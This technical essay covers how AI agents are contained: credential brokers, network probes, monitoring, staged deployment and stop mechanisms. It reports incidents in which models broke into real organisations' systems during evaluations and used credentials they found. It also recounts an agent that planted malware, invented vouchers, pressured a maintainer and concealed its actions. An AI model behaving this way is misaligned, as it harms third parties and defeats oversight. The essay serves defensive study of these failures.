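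Hardy's answer was the capability, which combines the name of a resource with the right to use it. The compiler would have received a capability for the user's output file from the user, and that capability would not have worked for the bills. CapSeal applies this idea by giving the agent a handle for one kind of request instead of a general right to use a token. For the build repair, the broker's rules might be:

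```
GET        issues.internal/issues/4127      tracker token, read-only
GET, POST  git.internal/payments.git/...    payments token
anything else                               refuse
```

An attacker can inject a comment telling the agent to copy code from billing, but no rule attaches a credential to that request. If the broker misreads the path, the repository host still rejects the request because the token covers only payments. In the 2025 case, a rule and a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from accessing the private ones.

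Checking only a request's method and path is too coarse for some services. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which a client usually sends every operation to the same address and names the operation in the request's body. A broker that checked only method and path could not distinguish changing a domain from deleting a storage volume. CapSeal can compare the body with a description of the permitted request before it uses the credential. A broker for Railway could do the same to allow domain changes and refuse deletions.

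For remote logins over SSH, Jin and colleagues have the broker run the command itself instead of lending the agent the key. The broker first checks the machine, the user and the command against a template. It also compares the machine's identity with a stored copy, so the agent cannot redirect the login to another machine. This requires changes to programs that expect to use the key directly.

A broker that serves several clients can itself be a confused deputy. Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers use one identity at an outside service for all the clients that connect to them, so a user's consent for one client can appear to cover another. The protocol therefore requires such servers to get the user's consent for each client separately.

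### The broker as a target

A broker holds credentials in one place that used to be spread across sandboxes, so an attacker gains more by taking over the broker than by taking over any single sandbox. As an example of this risk, Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face's disclosure in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to the secrets of applications it hosts.

The broker has outside access and can be reached from the sandbox, like the package service that OpenAI's agents took over. If many runs share a broker, a flaw in it can expose all their credentials. *Caging the Agents* describes giving each agent its own broker in a neighbouring container. The broker holds that agent's credentials and limits the size and number of the agent's requests. An attacker who controls the agent can then misuse its broker but doesn't get the raw keys. The neighbouring container needs to be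 isolated as strongly as the sandbox.

Nous Research lists other targets for an attacker. The broker holds real keys in memory, where another program running under the same user account might read them. An attacker who steals the private key of the broker's certificate authority and redirects the sandbox's traffic can impersonate the broker. Jin and colleagues suggest running the broker in hardware-protected memory, but their prototype does not do this and assumes that no attacker has administrator rights on the machine.

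By default, Hermes refuses to start a Docker sandbox if the broker is not running. An operator can turn this off, but then the real keys go back into the sandbox and traffic goes out directly.

### Credentials the agent finds

A broker controls the credentials an operator lends, but an agent may find others in old settings files, logs or databases, as happened with the token at PocketOS. SecurityWeek reported that in one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a model under test found a password on an outside organisation's system, used it to gain administrator access and then collected more credentials.

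Being able to log in with a credential does not mean that an agent is authorised to use it. Whoever created the credential authorised a particular person or program for a particular purpose, and leaving it in a readable file does not extend that permission to others. An agent that finds a developer's token during the build repair should report its location without trying it, even if the token would give access to the missing version of the library.

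*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measured how often agents with restricted accounts used an administrator's password stored in a database table. In the main experiment's 4,032 trials, the password appeared in a tool's output 106 times, and the agent used it 24 times (23%). Eighteen of these uses came from a task that the agent could not complete with its restricted account. All 24 came from two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, so the rate may not apply to stronger ones.

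Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested larger models on continuations of real coding sessions. The simulated user asked the agent to push its work, the service rejected the agent's own credential, and a named colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra each misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, with DeepSeek doing so most often. Even at a rate of 1%, a company that ran 1,000 such sessions would expect about ten misuses.

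The way a credential is described can change these rates greatly. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, gave agents a memory that held logins from earlier users. The agents rarely used another person's login when the memory also held the current user's. When the researchers removed the user's own login and presented another person's as if it were the user's, seven models used it in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%.

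In 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the memory named the owners, naming them reduced this misuse from 92 runs to one. Naming the wrong owner restored much of the misuse, so the name has to come from a reliable record. Because a label still relies on the model to act on it, So and colleagues treat labels as a second layer behind access control. Separate storage for each user would remove the exposure.

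### Refusing logins the broker did not issue

The most direct control is to have the broker discard any credential that comes from the sandbox. CapSeal rejects requests that already contain an authorization header, and Vercel's firewall can replace the header, as Tuttle explains. If the agent finds a developer's token and uses it to push to payments, the broker swaps it for the run's own token, so the push has only the authority the operator gave this run. This rule also protects against credentials supplied by an attacker, such as the API key in the Cowork demonstration.

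The broker has to check several parts of a request for credentials. Some services accept a key in the web address, login pages usually take the password in the body of a POST request, and Chen and colleagues found a skill that sent its author's login cookie with every request. The broker can block login pages, which would also stop an agent that guesses a password, as Google's Gemini did in May. It cannot do any of this for connections it doesn't decrypt, or for tools that run outside the sandbox with their own network access.

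The service can refuse logins too. In 127 of 288 trials of a separate task in the database study, agents tried to log in under names they had guessed. The database rejected every attempt, but it would have accepted a correct password. A service that requires proof of possession of a private key can also refuse a valid token that the agent has copied from a file, provided the key is stored elsewhere. Ganesan's design also checks the signed permissions and uses a counter that reveals a copied key. For older services that accept only passwords, the company can allow logins only from the broker's network address. This stops an agent that bypasses the broker, but not one whose login passes through it.

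## Checking that the boundary exists before and during a run

All of these controls depend on settings that somebody can get wrong. In 2026, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test environments, supplied by the security firm Irregular, had a live internet connection, but neither company knew this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

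Anthropic found the error only because OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on July 21 prompted it to check its own records. It began the review on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and by July 24 had identified three incidents, in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

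### Six runs out of 141,006

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Six led to a break-in. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden string. The three incidents involved three models, which reacted differently once their targets began to look real.

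| Model | Runs | Reaction to signs that the target was real | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised a real company, and continued in all four runs | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, and entered a security vendor's database |
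| Internal research model | 1 | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had signed the sites' certificates and partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026.

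In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped unprompted, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. In a later assessment, Anthropic replayed the research model from points in its transcript, and the model continued the attack in most replays. This weakens the earlier suggestion, since the original stop may have been luck.

### Why the rate does not measure open environments

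Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This is the rate of break-ins, and it says little about how often the network was open. The two are related by

P(break-in) = P(open network) × P(break-in | open network)

If 1% of the runs had an open network, about one in 235 of those runs ended in a break-in. If every run had an open network, the rate was one in 23,500. The review's total is consistent with both rates. A model that finds its flag quickly has no reason to try the internet, so its transcript will look the same whether the network was open or closed. Opus 4.7 found the real company only after it had trouble reaching the simulated one.

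The runs are also not independent, because one wrong setting in a shared environment opens the boundary for every run that uses it. The number of faulty environments could therefore be very small or very large. Counting them would require testing the environments or checking their network logs.

The count of break-ins was incomplete too. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had used an AI-driven search to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brings the total to seven runs, but the seventh was not among the 141,006, so dividing seven by that number would not give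 a correct rate.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Raftari takes the episode to show that an audit is only as credible as its coverage. The second search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but there were only four, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Anthropic could measure the search better by planting different kinds of artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

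### The same partner at Google and OpenAI

Irregular also tested other companies' models. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed three break-ins by Gemini during an Irregular exercise in May. In one, Gemini guessed a password. In the other two, it found credentials in a public repository and used them to enter protected systems. Google says that the model stopped each time after identifying the target as a real company.

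Google has not published a technical report, so the public record consists of statements to reporters and what they learned from others. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems. Raftari points out that the model version, the logs and the length of the access are unknown, and treats any account of the cause as provisional. Irregular's spokesperson, however, told Sabin that the case involved the same security issues as the incidents at other laboratories. The claim that Gemini stopped is encouraging if true, but Gemini had already gained access to the systems by then.

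OpenAI (2026) described a similar case on August 4. Irregular had told its models that they had no internet access, but the environment was open to the internet by mistake, and a model exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Anthropic's and Google's tests also included a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Sabin also lists Meta among the laboratories with breaches in Irregular's tests.

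Several laboratories had therefore relied on one supplier's environment without discovering that it was open to the internet. A source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Trying to open a public web page from inside the environment would have exposed the misunderstanding in seconds, and a better contract might have prevented it. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues.

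### A check that can refuse to start the run

Raftari's rule is that "No internet access" is "not a control". Somebody has to measure the connections before and during every run. For any agent, the procedure could be:

1. List the routes that the agent must not have, including the indirect ones through permitted services.
2. Try each route from inside the sandbox, and from any other machine that the agent can control or instruct.
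3. Refuse to start the run if any attempt succeeds or gives an unclear result.
4. Repeat the attempts while the agent works.
5. Compare the traffic that the operator declared with the traffic that actually occurs.

For the build repair, the company would first set up a canary, a server of its own outside the company network. Small test programs in the sandbox, called probes, try to contact the canary, so a successful probe harms nobody. The canary also records what arrives, because a probe that gets data out but receives no reply would report a failure.

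| Probe | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Connect directly to the canary, over IPv4 and IPv6 | No connection |
| Look up a one-time name in the canary's domain | No answer, and no query at the canary |
| Ask the proxy for the canary's web page | 403 error |
| Contact the cloud metadata address | No connection |
| Ask for the billing repository's list of branches | 403 error |
| Ask the mirror for a public package it does not hold | "Not found", and no outgoing request from the mirror |
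| Push a test commit whose build contacts the canary | Nothing arrives at the canary |
| Download version 4.1 of the library | Success |

In the company's network described earlier, the build server downloads libraries directly from the internet. The checks on the sandbox's own connections would pass, but the test commit would reach the canary, so the harness would not start the agent. The company would then close the build server's route and run the whole list of checks again.

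The Mythos 5 incident shows why testing only the machine where the agent starts isn't enough. According to Anthropic's timeline, the model reached the internet at about its thirtieth action, using credentials it had found inside the exercise. A probe from its first container might have found no internet access. The environment's designers expected the model to break into other machines, so those machines needed probes as well.

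The last row of the table tests whether the agent can still do its work, since the other rows test only for access that should be missing. The company should also run the probes once in a sandbox that it has deliberately left open. If they don't report the openings there, a clean result elsewhere isn't evidence that the boundary works.

Two further checks take little effort. The harness can look up each permitted name and compare the address with the one the operator expects. It can also check that the task is possible. Here it would find that the build requires version 4.2, which the mirror doesn't have. The operator could get that version approved or tell the agent that 4.1 is acceptable, and the agent would have less reason to search elsewhere.

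### Checks while the agent works

A check at the start of a run won't detect a setting that changes an hour later. An administrator might open the mirror's internet connection to fetch a package for somebody else and forget to close it. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for such a change to happen.

If the probes run every *T* minutes, an opening that stays open goes unnoticed for at most *T* minutes and for *T*/2 on average. If an opening lasts only *d* minutes, with *d* less than *T*, the probes have a *d*/*T* chance of catching it. With probes every ten minutes, a two-minute opening would escape notice 80% of the time. Probing more often helps, but a continuous record of traffic is better at catching short openings that the agent uses.

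Let *D* be the set of connections that the operator has declared and *O* the set that the firewall, the proxy and the services have recorded. The run may continue as long as *O* \ *D*, the connections observed but not declared, is empty. For the build repair, a comparison might find:

```
declared:  sandbox -> mirror, repository host, tracker
           mirror  -> none

observed:  sandbox -> mirror (212 requests)
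           sandbox -> repository host (14)
           sandbox -> tracker (2)
           mirror  -> 203.0.113.7 (1)        # not declared
```

The sandbox has behaved as declared, but the single request from the mirror should end the run. A log of only the sandbox's traffic would not contain that request. After the run, the reverse difference, *D* \ *O*, lists permissions that the agent never used and that the operator may be able to remove.

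The agent must not be able to alter these records. An agent that controls its sandbox could interfere with a probe running there, so the check should rely on the canary and on logs kept outside the sandbox. Running probes in a second, identical sandbox would avoid this interference but would miss any change that affects only the agent's sandbox.

The comparison will produce false alarms at first, for instance when the mirror contacts a time server that nobody thought to declare. It also can't detect misuse of a declared connection, such as a message hidden in the choice of packages.

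### Anthropic's changes to its tests

Anthropic acknowledged in its August 31 account that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it, and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, it stops the call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations for escapes. In those that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach unauthorised outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

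Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says it follows them itself:

- **A sealed sandbox by default.** The only outside connection goes to the model's own API, and the API keys stay outside the environment. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- **An escape test by the model itself.** The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.
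- **A solvable task.** The tester confirms that the challenge has a solution, because agents that face a broken one look for other ways to complete it.
- **Boundaries phrased as instructions.** The prompt should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".
- **A live monitor that knows the scope.** If a run goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

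The change of wording is easy to make and well founded. An instruction still applies if the network is open by mistake, but a false statement of fact gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The escape test is harder to interpret. It can reveal routes nobody had listed, but a model that finds none may have missed one, or may have searched less thoroughly than it would when stuck on a task.

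During training, ending a run whenever the classifier flags it can teach the model to evade the classifier. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in reinforcement learning to avoid creating this incentive.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July incidents, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. But a set of monitors that read the model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Raftari therefore recommends judging a run by its tool calls, destinations and changes of privilege, even when the stated reasons look harmless. Comparing declared and observed traffic follows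 this recommendation because it doesn't use the model's stated reasons.

### OpenAI's autumn pause

When a model got through the gap in DNS filtering on September 20, OpenAI had a written argument for why its training was safe. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the argument rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that got through.

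The first assumption was false, but the second held. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. OpenAI's target, set in August, was 30 minutes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed. A check before a run should therefore include a drill, in which the operator deliberately triggers the monitor and confirms that the run ends. In the build repair, one undeclared connection to the canary would be enough for this drill.

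OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This pause was separate from the two-week halt to some reinforcement learning that OpenAI described on August 18. The condition for resuming was stricter than in July, when OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations soon after repairing a known flaw. This time, it wanted to confirm that the gap was closed and carry out further attacks on the system before resuming.

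On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation use them, and OpenAI calls them a goal it is still working towards. The September incident suggests testing such a document by checking whether each assumption in it has a measurement attached.

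OpenAI's most capable models now train without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, its strongest models continually test the containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI's October account of these tests groups the findings under escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

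A fixed list of probes needs few enough resources to run before every task, and it catches ordinary mistakes such as the one in Irregular's environment. It would probably not have caught the September gap unless somebody had already thought of that kind of lookup. Continual testing by a strong model can search for such gaps, though it needs many more resources, and each gap it finds can become a new probe.

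### What a passed check proves

A passed check shows only that the attempts it made, from the machines it ran on, failed at that time. In July, OpenAI's rebuilt package service blocked the agents' first attempts to reach the internet, but they then got through by exploiting another flaw.

Assurance grows slowly with the number of failed escape attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* when every attempt fails. After 3,000 failed attempts, *p* could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean about 141 escapes over 141,006 runs that tried equally hard. Real attempts are less informative than this calculation assumes, because copies of one model tend to try the same ideas, and next year's model may have better ones.

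The usual reply is that no single check has to be perfect if other layers are behind it. Raftari wants a separate policy layer that refuses actions outside the signed scope even when the isolation has failed. In the build repair, if somebody opened the firewall by mistake, the broker would still not attach a credential to a request for the billing repository.

Raftari also suggests scoring each layer from 0 to 1 and taking the lowest score as the overall assurance, or multiplying the scores if the layers fail independently. With 0.95 for the network and 0.4 for monitoring, these methods give 0.4 and 0.38. Both methods suit systems in which every layer has to work. If the monitor can end a run before any damage is done, it is a backup, and the chances of failure should be multiplied instead: 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, for an assurance of 0.97. The scores would be guesses, since Raftari reports no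 data for them. The main benefit of the exercise is that an operator has to decide which layers back each other up.

Anthropic's incidents show that layers that look separate can share a weakness. The prompt's claim that the environment was simulated contributed to the model's misjudgement of its targets. The model then repeated the claim in its reasoning, which misled the monitors that read it. A firewall log doesn't have this weakness, which is a good reason to have at least one layer that doesn't rely on anything the model writes.

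Outside audits can cover another part of the remainder. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. The investigation will initially run for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. An outside auditor can question which records a company chose to search, and preparing for this investigation had already exposed the missing set of records, which contained the fourth incident. But METR is examining past runs and cannot tell whether somebody has opened a connection since then, so each new run still needs its own probes.

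## Letting agents act on live systems

A probe can confirm that a forbidden route is closed, but some tasks need an open route to a real system. An agent that deploys its own repair has to change a production service, and an agent that tests a company's defences has to attack them. In both cases the network has to let the agent connect, so staying in scope depends on what the agent does afterwards.

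### AISI's test on the open internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents this kind of access. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran seven models on the ranges, 122 times in total. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's own systems, but the agents could reach the whole internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also turned off the cyber classifiers, the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

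The prompt asked the agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. Almost every real system was therefore on neither list.

Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

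| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These figures are poor estimates of how often each model would overstep elsewhere, because the runs influenced each other. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

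In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and put pressure on a real maintainer, who refused to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the sequence lasting 34.5 hours. The diagram also shows that the agent had found the project by searching for keywords and apparently believed it was part of the exercise.

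GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside network services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although the setup didn't work and there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted it.

AISI found no real-world harm, but in several cases it attributes this to people being careful. A member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Opening the code on an ordinary computer would have been much worse.

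### Why the agents went beyond the range

AISI mainly attributes the overstepping to the agents' persistence with a hard task. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. The error can't be the whole cause, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

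AISI also accepts that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The evaluation itself had no live monitoring. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub.

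The stated purpose of the internet access was to download tools, which only requires reading. Nearly everything that went wrong required writing, such as creating accounts, sending messages or proposing code. A proxy that allowed only GET requests to a list of download sites, without logins, would have allowed the downloads and blocked most of the 19 actions, along with the connection to Tor. It would not have blocked everything, because GET requests can carry a little data out and some badly designed sites make changes in response to them.

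AISI has since promised to build into its cyber ranges the fine-grained network controls it already used in other evaluations, to monitor evaluations live, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in the meantime. On October 1, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the promised changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

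### Deploying the build repair in stages

Suppose the company now wants the build-repair agent to deploy its fix. The payments service runs on 50 servers and handles 200 payments a minute. A cautious deployment would go as follows:

1. **Read access.** The agent starts with a credential that can read the service's logs and settings but not change them. If it turns out that the fault is somewhere else, the task ends here and the agent never needs more.
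2. **A copy of production data.** The agent tests the repaired build on a copy of the payments database, with customers' names and card numbers replaced. The copy has its own credentials, which don't work on the original. PocketOS had a separate staging environment too, but the token its agent found there worked on production.
3. **A proposed change.** The agent submits the new build, its target and the command that would undo the deployment. The proposal includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the build's contents. A person reviews the proposal and approves that hash.
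4. **A check of build and target.** A deployment service outside the sandbox confirms that the build still has the approved hash and that the target is the right one. Only this service holds the credential that can change production.
5. **A small trial.** The service installs the build on one server and waits. If too many payments fail, it restores the old build without asking the agent.
6. **The remaining servers.** If the trial goes well, the service updates the other 49 in batches.

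A smaller trial exposes fewer payments to the new code but is more likely to miss a fault. One server handles 200 ÷ 50 = 4 payments a minute, so a ten-minute trial exposes 40 payments, compared with 2,000 if all 50 servers had changed at once. If the new build makes 1 payment in 100 fail, the chance that at least one of the 40 fails is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, so the trial would miss the fault about two times out of three. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the trial would need 299 payments, which would take about 75 minutes on one server.

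Restoring the old build also doesn't undo what the new one did. If the new build charged some customers twice, the company has to find and refund them. Where possible, the company should replace permanent operations with delayed ones. For example, the service can mark records as deleted and remove them a week later, much as Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. The agent must not hold a credential that can skip the delay or erase the backups. A person must approve each payment, email or other step that can't be undone.

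Rate and spending limits restrict the damage from mistakes that get past the other safeguards. If the service accepts at most *k* changes an hour and nobody notices a problem for *t* hours, there are at most *kt* changes to repair. A spending limit on the cloud account caps the bill if an agent keeps starting new machines. Both limits have to be outside the sandbox so that the agent can't raise them.

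The system has to check the target's identity before the agent logs in. Raftari draws this lesson from the Gemini break-ins, where the model reportedly stopped each time, but only after it had gained access. Logging in to find out who owns a system is unauthorised access if the system turns out to belong to somebody else. In the build repair, the deployment service would compare the target's cloud account number and environment with the scope manifest. It should get both details from the cloud provider, not from the agent, because an agent can be confidently wrong, as Mythos 5 apparently was about the open-source project.

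These steps slow the repair, and a company may reasonably skip some of them for a website that only staff use. The check on the target is quick enough to keep everywhere.

### Rules of engagement for penetration tests

In a penetration test, a company authorises someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses. The two sides first agree on rules of engagement, which set out which systems the tester may attack, when, and by what methods. A human tester reads and follows these rules, but an agent needs limits that hold even if it misreads or ignores them.

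Suppose the company hires an agent to test a copy of its payments service. The rules might translate as follows.

| Rule in the agreement | Limit outside the model | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only the 16 test servers | Firewall permits 10.20.4.16/28 and nothing else | Other systems that the test servers can reach |
| Work from 22:00 to 04:00 | Firewall rule and credentials expire at 04:00 | Programs the agent has left running on a target |
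| Do not overload the service | Proxy allows 20 requests a second | One request that crashes the service |
| Do not change data | Database account can only read | Changes made through a flaw in the application |
| Do not deceive staff | No route to email, chat or sign-up pages | Messages left inside a permitted system |

Addresses and times translate well into rules, but a small mistake can matter. The notation /28 covers 16 addresses and /24 covers 256, so one wrong digit would add 240 addresses to the test. Addresses in a public cloud can also pass from one customer to another, so the company should confirm on the day of the test that it still owns each one.

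A proxy can't reliably tell a request that exploits a flaw to read a record from one that deletes the record, because the two may look almost the same. Running the test on a copy of the live system helps more than any filter, because losing data from a copy matters little.

A successful attack also gives the agent access to a new machine, which has its own network connections and credentials. The firewall therefore has to surround the targets as well as the sandbox. Using passwords the agent finds would be out of scope in the build repair, but here the rules may allow it on the listed addresses only. Some attacks spread on their own, as Mythos 5's malicious package did in Anthropic's evaluation. A test that includes software supply chains needs a private package registry, so that nobody outside the test can install what the agent publishes.

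OpenAI sells access to models made for this kind of work, including GPT-6 Cyber, which it classes as Critical, above the High rating of GPT-5.6 Cyber. Customers must pass a review to use its cyber access programme, and GPT-6 Cyber also requires a list of permitted IP addresses before the customer sends requests. However, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, this approval covers only access to the model and does not configure the customer's tools, environment or scope. An approved company could still point the model at the wrong network.

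OpenAI leaves developers to build the enforcement system themselves. It advises them to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope before it runs, refuse unauthorised actions, and pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them. File and network limits should work independently of this review, and if the review is unavailable, the action should not run.

Tools such as OpenShell's proxy and KAIJU's checker exist for the individual parts. A company that uses them in a penetration test should expect the agent to probe them too, and should keep them off the list of targets.

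### Stopping a run

Any of these limits can fail, so somebody has to be able to stop the agent. OpenAI has changed how it decides whether to stop a run since its staff let a flagged one continue in June. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff who receive a severe alert can now end the experiment, and the company is working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds. It is also defining who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

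It makes sense for more people to be able to stop a run than to restart it. An unnecessary stop in the build repair causes some delay, but an unnecessary restart could repeat the damage. OpenAI uses a milder version for long-running agents. A monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. This suits an agent doing the user's own work, but would suit one attacking a stranger's server poorly, because the user may want the task finished.

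Stopping the model is only part of the job. A script that the agent has started will keep running in the sandbox, and a stolen token will keep working somewhere else. To stop the build-repair agent completely, the company would have to:

- block the sandbox's network traffic, so that nothing further reaches a live system
- revoke the run's credentials, including any it has created
- refuse the harness's requests to the model
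- end the programs in the sandbox, after saving a copy of the machine for investigators
- remove what the agent has left on outside systems, such as accounts, messages and scheduled jobs

AISI ended all the runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. This clean-up was part of containment because other agents had already been using the abandoned accounts.

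A deployment needs one exception. If the company stops the agent when only 20 of the 50 servers have the new build, the payments service may be running two versions that don't work together. The deployment service should therefore keep running after the agent stops and return all the servers to the old build.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's system of the same name for stopping models, which connects to every research job that runs a model, including training and evaluation, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how the system stops a job. A monitor sends Control Room the job's identity. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

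The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to check every request afresh. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of this shortcut. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers. An agent therefore gains nothing by attacking it, but an ordinary fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

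AISI contained its incident within about an hour. The table shows how many actions fit into an hour and 35 seconds, taken separately, at four rates. The first and last rates are assumptions. The second comes from Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and the third from METR's count of 70,000 messages and files, spread over the roughly 128 hours that the agents' message board was in use.

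| Rate | In one hour | In 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one action every 5 seconds | 720 | 7 |
| The attack on Hugging Face | 293 | 3 |
| Messages and files on the board | 547 | 5 |
| 1,000 agents, each acting every 5 seconds | 720,000 | 7,000 |

The two times cover different steps, however. AISI's hour started with an alert and included the time people needed to read transcripts and understand what was happening, and the time to isolate the machines. OpenAI's 35 seconds run from when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job to when the model stops producing output.

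Detection usually takes longer than either. Replacing AISI's hour with 35 seconds would have shortened a 34.5-hour sequence by less than 3%. OpenAI's monitoring took up to 15 minutes to catch the September breach. Adding 35 seconds brings the total to up to 935 seconds, enough for one agent to take 187 actions at the table's first rate.

Even an instant response to an alert can be too slow to stop a single destructive action, as the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. Stopping an agent faster helps against a long campaign like the one in AISI's test, but a company can only protect itself from a nine-second deletion by blocking the action beforehand or making it reversible. Rate limits help in both cases. If the agent is limited to one production change an hour, a slow response allows one or two changes instead of 720.

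### How much clear instructions help

AISI's agents had no instructions about the internet, and a few sentences might have prevented the incident. The best available figure comes from preliminary experiments in which OpenAI found a hundredfold reduction with its production Codex harness and system prompt. The baseline used the short, generic prompts that OpenAI gives to research models, so it is a fair comparison for many evaluations.

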